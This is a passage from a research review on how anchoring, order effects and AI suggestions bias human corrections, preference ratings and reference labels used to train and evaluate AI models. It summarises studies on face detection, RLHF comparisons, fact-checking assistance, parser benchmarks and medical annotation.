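The new experiments also showed that people can think a system's accuracy is changing when it is constant, which complicates any study of order. Participants thought the face detector got worse over the three rounds. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people in the analysis, participants reviewed a classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, and they thought it got better. Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the text experiment with the three sets of passages in every possible order and still saw perceived accuracy rise, so particular passages in particular positions were not the cause.

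The researchers attribute the contrast to the type of feedback, since a box has one right place but people can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a passage's subject. They acknowledge that they did not vary this directly, and that the text classifier also explained its outputs by highlighting words. Whatever the cause, people's opinions of a model can drift simply because they keep using it. A study comparing early with late errors therefore needs groups that differ only in the order of errors. Otherwise, researchers may mistake this drift for an order effect.

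### Blurred faces and 713 reviewers

Pesenti and colleagues designed the blurred-photograph task to test whether order matters in a setting closer to explanatory interactive learning. In two experiments, people corrected the model's boxes and the researchers scored the corrections. They blurred the images partly because they suspected the errors in Honeycutt and colleagues' photographs were too obvious for order to have an effect.

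In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed one session of 40 images. The model was right on 24 of them in every condition. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40, and for a third it stayed at 60. Half the wrong boxes missed the face completely, and the other half covered a quarter of it. Half the images were easy and half were hard, judging by how well people did in a pilot study.

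The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 images. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40, 60 or 80 per cent. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from users' feedback. In the second session, everyone saw the same images in the same order, and the model was right on 60 per cent of them. The trust ratings reported below for this experiment come from questionnaires, and the other results come from the second session.

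| | Model weak at first | Constant | Model strong at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of corrections, experiment 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy of corrections, experiment 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes on hard images, experiment 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with all boxes, experiment 2 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trust from 1 to 7, experiment 1 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
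| Trust from 1 to 7, experiment 2 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Accuracy is the share of the face's true box that the participant's final box covered, and agreement is the share of the model's box that it covered. The spread of scores within groups suggests that the true difference in average accuracy between the weak-first and strong-first groups is unlikely to exceed about three percentage points in either experiment. This is much better evidence against a large effect on accuracy than a small study's failure to find one.

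The clearest order effect was in agreement with wrong boxes on hard images, which was 0.19 among people who had seen many errors early and 0.24 in the other groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early failures make people more cautious. Even perfect corrections would have overlapped the wrong boxes by about 0.125 on average, because half of those boxes already covered a quarter of the face. Agreement exceeded this level by about 0.065 in the early-error group and 0.115 in the others, a large relative difference. But the effect applied to only 8 of the 40 images, so it changed average agreement over the whole session by about 0.01.

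Order also had small effects on accuracy, which depended on whether the model's box was right and are hard to explain together. In the first experiment, people who saw the strong model first scored 0.70 on wrong boxes, compared with 0.67 for the constant group. If early success had made them complacent, they should have done worse. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that practice helped them, because most of their wrong boxes came late in the session. In the second experiment, people who saw the weak model first scored 0.68 on wrong boxes, compared with 0.70 for those who saw the strong model first. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the model more because it seemed to improve, but they also say that both results could be noise.

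The second experiment is better controlled, because everyone judged the same final images after the same amount of practice. The first experiment confounded the order of errors with time on task. A third design, in which only the first half of an uninterrupted session differs between groups, would combine the advantages of both.

Pesenti and colleagues think people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed, which would help in feedback loops where the model is updated often. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because every participant heard about an update. Even without hearing about one, people might have forgotten or discounted the first session after seeing a few images from the second.

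### How good the corrections were

Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as high in quality, but the average accuracy of 0.76 in the first experiment is not far above the 0.65 that a participant would have scored by confirming every box without looking. The 24 right boxes would each have scored 1, the 8 partly wrong boxes 0.25 and the 8 completely wrong boxes 0. In the second experiment, where the final session had 12 partly wrong boxes and 4 completely wrong ones, the same strategy would have scored 0.675, compared with an actual average of 0.78.

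The modest overall gain combines large changes in both directions. In the first experiment, participants raised the average accuracy of wrong boxes from 0.125 to 0.69 but lowered that of right boxes from 1 to 0.80. On hard images with right boxes, the final box covered only about two thirds of the model's. Some of this overcorrection probably came from the instructions, which told people to move any box that could be even slightly better placed.

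With a more accurate model, people's corrections could make the boxes less accurate on average. If the model were right on 90 per cent of images and people performed as they did in the first experiment, the average accuracy of its boxes would fall from about 0.91 before correction to 0.79 afterwards. People would probably behave differently with such a model, and their feedback could still help identify where it fails. But feedback that is unaffected by order can still be a poor replacement for the model's own output.

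Image difficulty affected accuracy far more than the order of outputs did. In the first experiment, average accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on hard ones. At least in a task like this, a team would therefore improve its feedback more by using clearer images or allowing more time per item than by reordering the outputs.

### Why the studies disagree

The kitchen studies and the face studies measured different outcomes. Nourani and colleagues counted wrong answers about kitchen rules. They infer that early successes led people to rely too much on the tool, but concluding that these people would also give it worse feedback requires a further inference. A student might wrongly decide that staff had broken a rule and still correct the tool's mistakes in a particular video. Pesenti and colleagues scored the corrections people made, so their results bear more directly on debugging.

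Checking also took far more effort in the kitchen task than in the face task. To find out whether the tool had missed a pineapple, a student had to open and watch videos it had listed as non-matches, and Nourani and colleagues expected many students not to find such errors. Relying on an impression of the tool could save much of that work. A reviewer of a blurred photograph already has the whole item in view. This effort is c in the inequality above, and the difference would explain why order had a clearer effect in the kitchen task. Two other results fit this account. The clearest effect among the blurred faces was confined to hard images, and Beck and colleagues found no effect of the first three readings in a task that displayed each table beside the reading.

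In ordinary work, reviewers who trust a model can move on quickly, and those who don't can look for longer. Pesenti and colleagues gave everyone at most six seconds per image, though people could confirm a box early. This limit may have hidden an effect that depends on how long people choose to look. The 40 images also took at most four minutes, which left little time for boredom or habit to develop. Reviewers who work for hours may come to rely more on their impression of the model.

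The studies differ in all these respects at once, so none of these explanations has been tested directly. A useful experiment would vary both the order of errors and the effort needed to check outputs, while letting people correct the outputs at their own pace. If the effort explanation is right, early successes should increase undercorrection when checking is slow and make little difference when it is quick.

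For the moment, the results with faces are good evidence that order does little harm when reviewers can see the whole item and correct it at once. They are much weaker evidence about long medical scans or multi-page documents. The kitchen results are a reason for caution in those settings, although the smaller effect in the larger study suggests that the original estimate was too high.

### The pull of the box itself

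Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the order of boxes matters, not whether a box anchors the person who corrects it. Every participant saw a box on every image, so there is no comparison with boxes that people placed unaided. The three groups' average accuracy would still have been the same if the boxes had anchored all of them equally strongly.

The results are weak evidence of such an effect. People's final boxes were more accurate when the model's box was right than when it was wrong, by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. These gaps are several times larger than any effect of order on accuracy. Anchoring would produce them, but so would the task itself. A person can get a perfect score with one click when the model's box is right, but must place a box by hand when it is wrong, even if they know exactly where the face is. The right and wrong boxes also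 appeared on different images, and the images with wrong boxes may have been harder.

The pilot studies show how difficult it is to separate these causes. In the first, with 19 people, final boxes on hard images covered 63 per cent of the face when the model's box had missed the face completely, but only 41 per cent when the model's box had started a quarter of the way onto the face. Insufficient adjustment could explain this difference, but the researchers had picked those images because people did badly on them. In a second pilot, with 20 people and other images, the two figures were almost identical.

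To measure how strongly the box anchors people, researchers would have to show the same photograph to different people with a right box, a wrong box or no box. The radiotherapy study came close by varying the starting outline on the same scan. Nobody has yet combined that comparison with a change in the order of errors, so it remains unknown whether a run of good outputs makes the next bad one harder to correct fully.

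## Ratings and comparisons of language model answers

Anchoring is harder to detect when people compare language model answers than when they position boxes around faces in photographs. Researchers can measure how far a reviewer's box is from the face's correct position, but a language model's answer rarely has one correct rating. Developers instead ask people which of two answers is better, and they usually have no other record that shows whether the choice was right.

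### From a choice to a training signal

The best-known use of such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person reads a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

where σ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would make that choice. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent.

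Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. *Bridging the Gap* explains that they usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people and answers can score well without being good. A simpler method is to generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

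The formula treats a rater's choice as depending only on the two answers. If raters also lean towards the answer an AI critique favoured, training can't separate that lean from a difference in quality, and the reward model will give higher scores to whatever the favoured answers have in common.

### Expectations and missing alternatives

Raters could anchor on the answer they read first, an AI score or critique on the screen, or a reminder of their own earlier choice. *Bridging the Gap* warns that people shown only one answer may rate it too highly because they don't think of a better one. Showing a second answer gives them an alternative, but it doesn't help much if both contain the same mistake.

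A model's reputation may have a similar effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a GPT or Claude model on three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. A web page described the model accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who saw the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who saw the understated one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the people who saw the inflated description were mostly using the weakest models.

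This result is less certain because the paper's step-by-step account puts the first questionnaire before the description, while the rest of the paper treats the description as coming first. If the questionnaire came first, the description can't have caused the initial gap. Participants also rated a model as a whole after a long session, which is a different task from choosing between two answers.

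### Reading order

Few studies have directly tested whether reading order affects human raters, and the evidence suggests that any effect is small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of human comparisons, annotators preferred the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. The paper suggests that the later answer may make a stronger impression, which would be the opposite of anchoring on the first. It also notes that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, in which case order might have had no effect.

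Even if order caused the whole gap, it would do little harm in a dataset with randomised order. Under the reward model's formula, a rater who would otherwise pick the better answer 73 per cent of the time would pick it about 75 per cent of the time when it came second and 71 per cent when it came first, which averages out to 73. The effect would matter more if one model's answers always came second.

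*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, repeated a random 10 per cent of its comparisons with the answers in the opposite order. On average, human verdicts stayed the same in more than 90 per cent of these comparisons. Some of the remaining verdicts would probably have changed even without the reversal.

### A score or ranking on the screen

Researchers sometimes show people an AI's judgement and ask whether they agree with it. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), three people saw a language model's rankings of texts by qualities such as humour. Their agreement scored 14 out of 18, with partial agreement counted as half a point. The paper uses this result to validate the model as a judge. The three people did not first rank the texts themselves, so the rankings they saw may have anchored them.

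The most direct test of how a displayed score affects ratings used language models as the raters. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they described the text as a revision in the prompt and included a random earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower than they did without this information, by up to 0.7 points.

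In a second test, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 items that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22 per cent of them when the prompt left out the old label, but only 11 per cent when the prompt included it.

These results don't isolate anchoring on a number, because the prompt also contained an attempt number and the word "revision". For one text, GPT-4.1's score barely depended on how high the earlier score was, while for another it rose with the earlier score. People may react differently from GPT-4.1. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own.

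*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested human raters by moving a biasing sentence from one answer to the other within the same pair, so that differences in quality between the answers would cancel out. Researchers could move an AI's score in the same way to test whether it anchors human raters.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Some rating tasks remind people of their own choice and ask them to explain it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when the reminder is false. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

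In 182 of these 200 trials (91 per cent), the participant's written reason did not mention the swap. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another option. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 per cent of swaps at the time. Choice blindness differs from anchoring because the swap comes after the choice, so it cannot have influenced the choice. The answer displayed after the swap can at most anchor the person's explanation of the choice.

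The explanations suggest that this happened in a minority of trials:

| What the written reason contained | Share of the 200 trials |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Details that matched the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details that matched the swapped answer | 21% |
| Praise too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking. People whose reasons matched their real choice evidently remembered something about it. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Only 11 participants objected to any swap during the task, but nine more described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

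The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong or arbitrary. People can choose an answer for a good reason and later forget which one they chose, especially when a page shows them only one answer and tells them it was theirs. An ordinary RLHF system would have recorded the original choice correctly. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object corrupt the training data just as much as people who don't notice, but that is true only if the system records the swapped answer. Wu's separate experiments with corrupted labels test how such errors would affect a reward model, but the 91 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often they occur.

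The result implies that asking people to confirm or explain a recorded choice is a poor way to find recording errors. If someone clicks the wrong button, or software mixes up two answers, the person may well defend the mistake. The reasons people write after choosing are also weak evidence of why they made that choice.

Wu also reports that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is a more direct reason to doubt the labels. However, two people can disagree while each has a firm preference, and Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, which would have helped show whether their preferences were firm.

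### The same person, a different rating

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of these cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

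Some of the differences were extreme. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" (a greeting and an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different ratings to identical PRISM content. They classed 57 per cent as "non-attitudes", in which the person had no real opinion but had to enter something, and another 32 per cent as preferences constructed on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. This classification relies on judgements about the content, since both kinds look the same in the data. It also covers only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how many ratings in general lack a real opinion.

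People without a settled opinion are presumably easier to anchor, because they have little of their own to weigh against a score or verdict they are shown. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this. Their results show there is room for anchors to affect ratings, but not that anchors caused the changes they found.

They also argue that inconsistent ratings do not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

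Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so only the flips beyond that number are due to inconsistency. Strict raters may look reliable whether or not they are, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether the new labels are better, since there is no agreed right answer to compare them with. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

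### Checking an answer after reading it

An AI's opinion could sway raters most on answers they can't easily judge, which are also the ones they most need help with. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was right most of the time, and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

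After this work, participants were right 74 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer unread. A second group, which also received an AI-written list of points to check, scored 73 per cent. Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people took support for any part of the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. Another possible reason is that online sources are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

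Ten other people answered the questions with web searches alone. They also averaged 73 per cent, but the standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw the AI's answers. The two best unaided people scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 of the others, while the two worst scored 50 and 58. Anchoring would produce this pattern by pulling both weak and strong raters towards the AI's own accuracy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the unaided group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

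In an earlier experiment, 192 people each chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions, exactly one of which the model had answered wrongly when asked directly beforehand. Only 72 participants got that question right, and for 20 of them the model had supported the right answer during the chat.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison for wrong answers, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The arguments may reduce the influence of a wrong answer without giving people enough knowledge to find the right one.

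### Evidence alone, or a verdict as well

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied which parts of an AI assistant's output online raters saw when judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups each saw different parts of this output and a tenth group worked unaided, with about 72 people per group.

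The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. It was right on 60.5 per cent of these, less often than the unaided raters. The table shows how often raters were right, or how they compared with the unaided group.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
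| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest help improved accuracy the most when the AI was right and reduced it the most when the AI was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3 per cent. Quotations may have worked better because they save the rater some searching but let the rater draw the conclusion. The AI selects the quotations, so they can still be one-sided, but they did no measurable harm here.

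The evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Because the study compared nine forms of help, a result at least as strong as the one for quotations (p = 0.023) would turn up by chance about one time in five even if none of them had any effect. The study also does not show that a bare verdict is safer than one with a confidence score. The harm was barely statistically significant with the score and fell just short of significance without it, and that difference is too small to tell the two apart.

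The results also depend on the choice of sentences. Jain and colleagues focused on sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and some fuller forms of help did better than quotations when the AI's confidence was higher. They propose accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and having people judge the rest. Across all 1,918 sentences, this procedure was 91.3 per cent accurate when people had the quotations and 89.3 per cent accurate when they worked unaided, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain from quotations, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

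By a further round, practice had raised the average accuracy of unaided raters on the full set from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than they were without help. A likely reason is that skilled raters had less to gain from a right verdict and made more correct judgements that a wrong verdict could overturn.

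## Effects on agreement, test scores and trained models

Because people make mistakes when they label or rate items, many teams have several people judge each item and use the majority's answer. If the people make different mistakes, the others usually outvote whoever is wrong. But if most of them accept the same wrong suggestion, the majority's answer is wrong too.

### Five annotators and one wrong suggestion

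Suppose five annotators each give an item one of two labels, and the model has got the item wrong. Without seeing the model's label, each annotator errs independently with probability 0.3. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five are wrong, which has a probability of

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

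If seeing the model's wrong label raises each annotator's chance of error to 0.8, the majority is wrong 94 per cent of the time. Two annotators then agree more often, 68 per cent of the time, even though the labels are much worse.

Hiring more annotators doesn't correct errors caused by the suggestion, because extra annotators improve the majority's answer only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. With eleven annotators instead of five, the majority would be wrong 8 per cent of the time without the suggestion and 99 per cent of the time with it.

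A fair comparison must also include the items where the suggestions help. Suppose the model labels 90 per cent of items correctly, and seeing those labels cuts each annotator's error rate on them from 10 to 4 per cent. On the remaining items, the error rate rises from 30 to 80 per cent, as before.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by a single annotator | 12.0% | 11.6% |
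| Errors by the majority of five | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 80% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy, scored against the majority | 91% | 99% |

A single annotator does slightly better with suggestions, but the majority vote makes about four times as many errors with them as without. Almost all of those errors match the model's own, so a model that is 90 per cent accurate appears to be 99 per cent accurate.

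The numbers are invented, and they overstate how many errors a majority vote removes when annotators work without suggestions. In practice, many people make the same mistakes on hard items, and a majority vote doesn't remove those.

### What agreement can and can't show

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are good. Beck and colleagues warn that this may overestimate quality when annotators have all seen the same suggestions. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites the Penn Treebank project, where annotators agreed on 92.8 per cent of grammatical tags when they worked by hand and on 96.5 per cent when they corrected a tagger's output.

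That increase could mean that the tagger helped annotators find the right tags, or that they left the same wrong suggestions in place. The corrected tags also contained fewer errors, so some of the increase probably came from more accurate tagging, though the agreement figures alone could not have shown this. Suggestions can also lower agreement if one annotator follows a wrong suggestion and another rejects it.

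### Parsers scored on their own corrected output

In an early study, Berzak and colleagues showed how anchored labels affect test scores. They used two parsers, which are programs that identify the word each word in a sentence depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" and is its object. A parser's score was the share of words for which it got both the dependency and the relation right.

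Five students with months of practice worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers didn't know where each analysis came from. They also had to mark every word as approved or corrected, which made errors harder to overlook.

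The result was three sets of reference labels for the same sentences:

| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The Turbo and RBG parsers score almost the same on the labels that people wrote, but each scores clearly higher than the other on labels that began as its own output. A researcher who had started from either parser's output would therefore have concluded that that parser was the better one. Each parser also scores higher on labels that began as the other's output than on the human ones, presumably because the two make some of the same mistakes and the reviewers missed them.

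The higher scores would be justified if the parsers had been right where the human annotators were wrong. To check, the fifth student ranked the competing labels wherever the sets differed, without knowing their sources. The rankings favoured the human labels in 62 to 64 per cent of the differences from the Turbo-based set, depending on which part of the label differed, and in 57 to 61 per cent of the differences from the RBG-based set.

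The preference was 74 to 85 per cent when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser had produced, compared with 52 to 58 per cent when both parsers had produced the same label. Some of the points that the parsers gained on each other's labels may therefore have been justified.

Two people worked on each human analysis and only one on each parser-based analysis, so the extra attention may partly explain why the judges preferred the human analyses. It can't explain why each parser beat the other on the labels based on its own output, because both parser-based sets had a single reviewer per analysis.

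The human labels may also have been affected by anchoring. Reviewers kept 94.8 per cent of the first student's analyses unchanged in both parts. When two students independently analysed newspaper sentences, they agreed on only 88.3 per cent. The texts were different, but the gap suggests that people may anchor on a colleague's work as well as a program's.

The same newspaper sentences came from the Penn Treebank, an older benchmark whose makers produced its labels by correcting a tagger's output. Even after review, the students agreed with each other on 95.7 per cent of tags, while a widely used tagger matched the treebank's labels on 97.2 per cent. A program can outdo people by learning the treebank's conventions from its training data, but tendencies inherited from the tagger used to make the labels may also have raised the score.

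### GPT-4's score on labels it had suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found an even larger effect in a task without clear right answers. Their preregistered experiment had 410 online annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and could assign any of 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal", or none. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

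One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people labelling an excerpt chose, on average, 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had given it. With suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87 per cent of them, depending on the format. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent.

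Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 78 or 79 seconds per excerpt with a list and 66 seconds with highlighted options, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking the assisted groups to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group. Those checks used excerpts that people had readily agreed on, so they give little evidence of how carefully annotators treated the harder ones.

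Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which is calculated from precision (the share of the model's labels that the reference also contains) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives a label to 20 excerpts and the reference gives it to 10, and 8 excerpts get it from both. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53. If annotators who see the model's suggestions give the label to 18 excerpts, including 16 of the model's 20, F1 measured against their labels rises to 0.84.

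In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those made with its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations. The score rose most for some of the labels on which it had been lowest. For "health education and support" it rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while for discussion of life after the pandemic it stayed at 0.81. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an openly available model, its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

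The unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, so the lower scores aren't the models' true scores. With 20 labels to consider, they could easily have overlooked some that a list would have brought to mind, so the assisted labels may be better in some respects. Llama's labels also matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. The models may share an interpretation of the labels that differs from most people's, or the human majority may be noisy. Scoring each model on labels made with the other's suggestions, as Berzak and colleagues did with parsers, would help show how much of the increase is specific to the model that made the suggestions.

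Whatever the cause, the suggestions changed what a social scientist would conclude from the data. Without them, majorities found 4 excerpts in which someone had based a health decision on data. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, majorities found 19, and the least common of three personal motives rose to a tie for second.

Using a model to find mistakes in existing labels carries a related risk, since the corrected data may favour the models most similar to the one that found the mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that cleaning validation data this way helped researchers select better models, but for this reason advises against using such data to compare different families of models.

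### When rankings barely change

Anchoring doesn't always affect reference labels this much. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compared the classes people gave to objects in photographs with and without a proposed class on the screen. The proposal clearly influenced people's choices in Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs, and for kitchen objects in COCO, another collection. The effect was weak or absent in the street scenes of KITTI, probably because those objects are easier to tell apart.

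An anchor can also change individual labels while leaving a benchmark's overall ranking almost unchanged. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) studied professional assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who graded passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. These grades were used to rank 77 search systems. The assessors worked unaided on some queries and saw the passages grouped by GPT-4o's grades on others. For a third set of queries, GPT-4o removed passages it graded as irrelevant, but the assessors didn't see its grades for the rest.

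The table uses Kendall's τ to show how closely the ranking from the assessors' grades matched the ranking from GPT-4o's grades. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What GPT-4o contributed | Average match on a single query | Match over all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Removed passages it considered irrelevant | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Removed those passages and showed its grades | 0.72 | 0.87 |

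On single queries, the match was closest when assessors could see the grades, as expected from anchoring. The difference between 0.62 and 0.72 is the better estimate of the anchoring effect, because both conditions excluded the same kind of passage. Over about 30 queries, however, the grades made no visible difference to the ranking of the 77 systems.

One likely reason is that many of the shifts helped and hurt different systems on different queries and so cancelled out. The overall rankings were also very similar already, so anchoring could not bring them much closer. The conditions are hard to compare directly because each used different queries, and the assessors chose queries that interested them.

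This isn't evidence that anchored labels are generally safe for comparing systems. In the parser experiment, the program that supplied the anchor was also one of the systems being compared, and anchoring shifted the reference labels in its favour across all the sentences.

### One set of students, two sets of reference labels

The measured benefit of AI advice can also depend on which labels count as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high school students with no medical training looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did so once alone and once with a classifier's help, four weeks apart. With the classifier, they gave a first answer, saw its answer and then gave a final one.

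The classifier had learned from labels in the public repository that supplied the images. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on 70 per cent of them according to those labels. They scored the students first against the repository labels, then against the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training, who had not seen those labels or the classifier's answers.

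| Reference labels | Images scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

Most of the apparent benefit came from the other 23 images, which the panel considered indeterminate. After seeing the AI's answer, students changed theirs towards the repository label 116 times and away from it 26 times on these images, compared with 68 and 33 times on the 27 clear images. The benefit was not significant when the researchers counted all 23 indeterminate images as healthy or all 23 as diseased.

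Two secondary tests on the 27 clear images found a small benefit from the AI (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046), so the panel's labels don't prove that the AI was useless. In the main analysis, even the repository labels showed no significant benefit on those images (p = 0.087). The difference in the table therefore comes more from which images the researchers scored than from any labels the panel changed.

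The conclusion differed between the two sets of expert labels, but Baltay and colleagues stress that neither set is known to be closer to the truth. The panel members agreed with one another only slightly better than chance when they first graded the images. Their grades were also higher on average than the repository's, which might reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes in the repository.

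It also found no evidence that the classifier had copied errors from the repository. The classifier matched the repository on 61 per cent of images where the panel disagreed with the repository, compared with 82 per cent where the panel agreed with it.

The choice of reference also affects estimates of how readily people accept bad advice. The share of the students' final answers in the AI session that accepted a wrong suggestion was 15.6 per cent under the repository labels and 7.8 per cent under the panel's. Slightly more than half of this drop came from leaving out the indeterminate images, and the rest from the panel's new labels for five images. An undercorrection rate from a set of ambiguous images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided when the model was wrong.

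### From anchored labels to a retrained model

When a team trains a model on anchored labels, the damage depends partly on the kind of label. Suppose that people give numbers or outlines that put weight w on the model's output, that their own estimates are right on average and that the retrained model learns their answers exactly. Each round of correction then leaves a share w of the previous error, so after k rounds the remaining error is

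wᵏ · initial error

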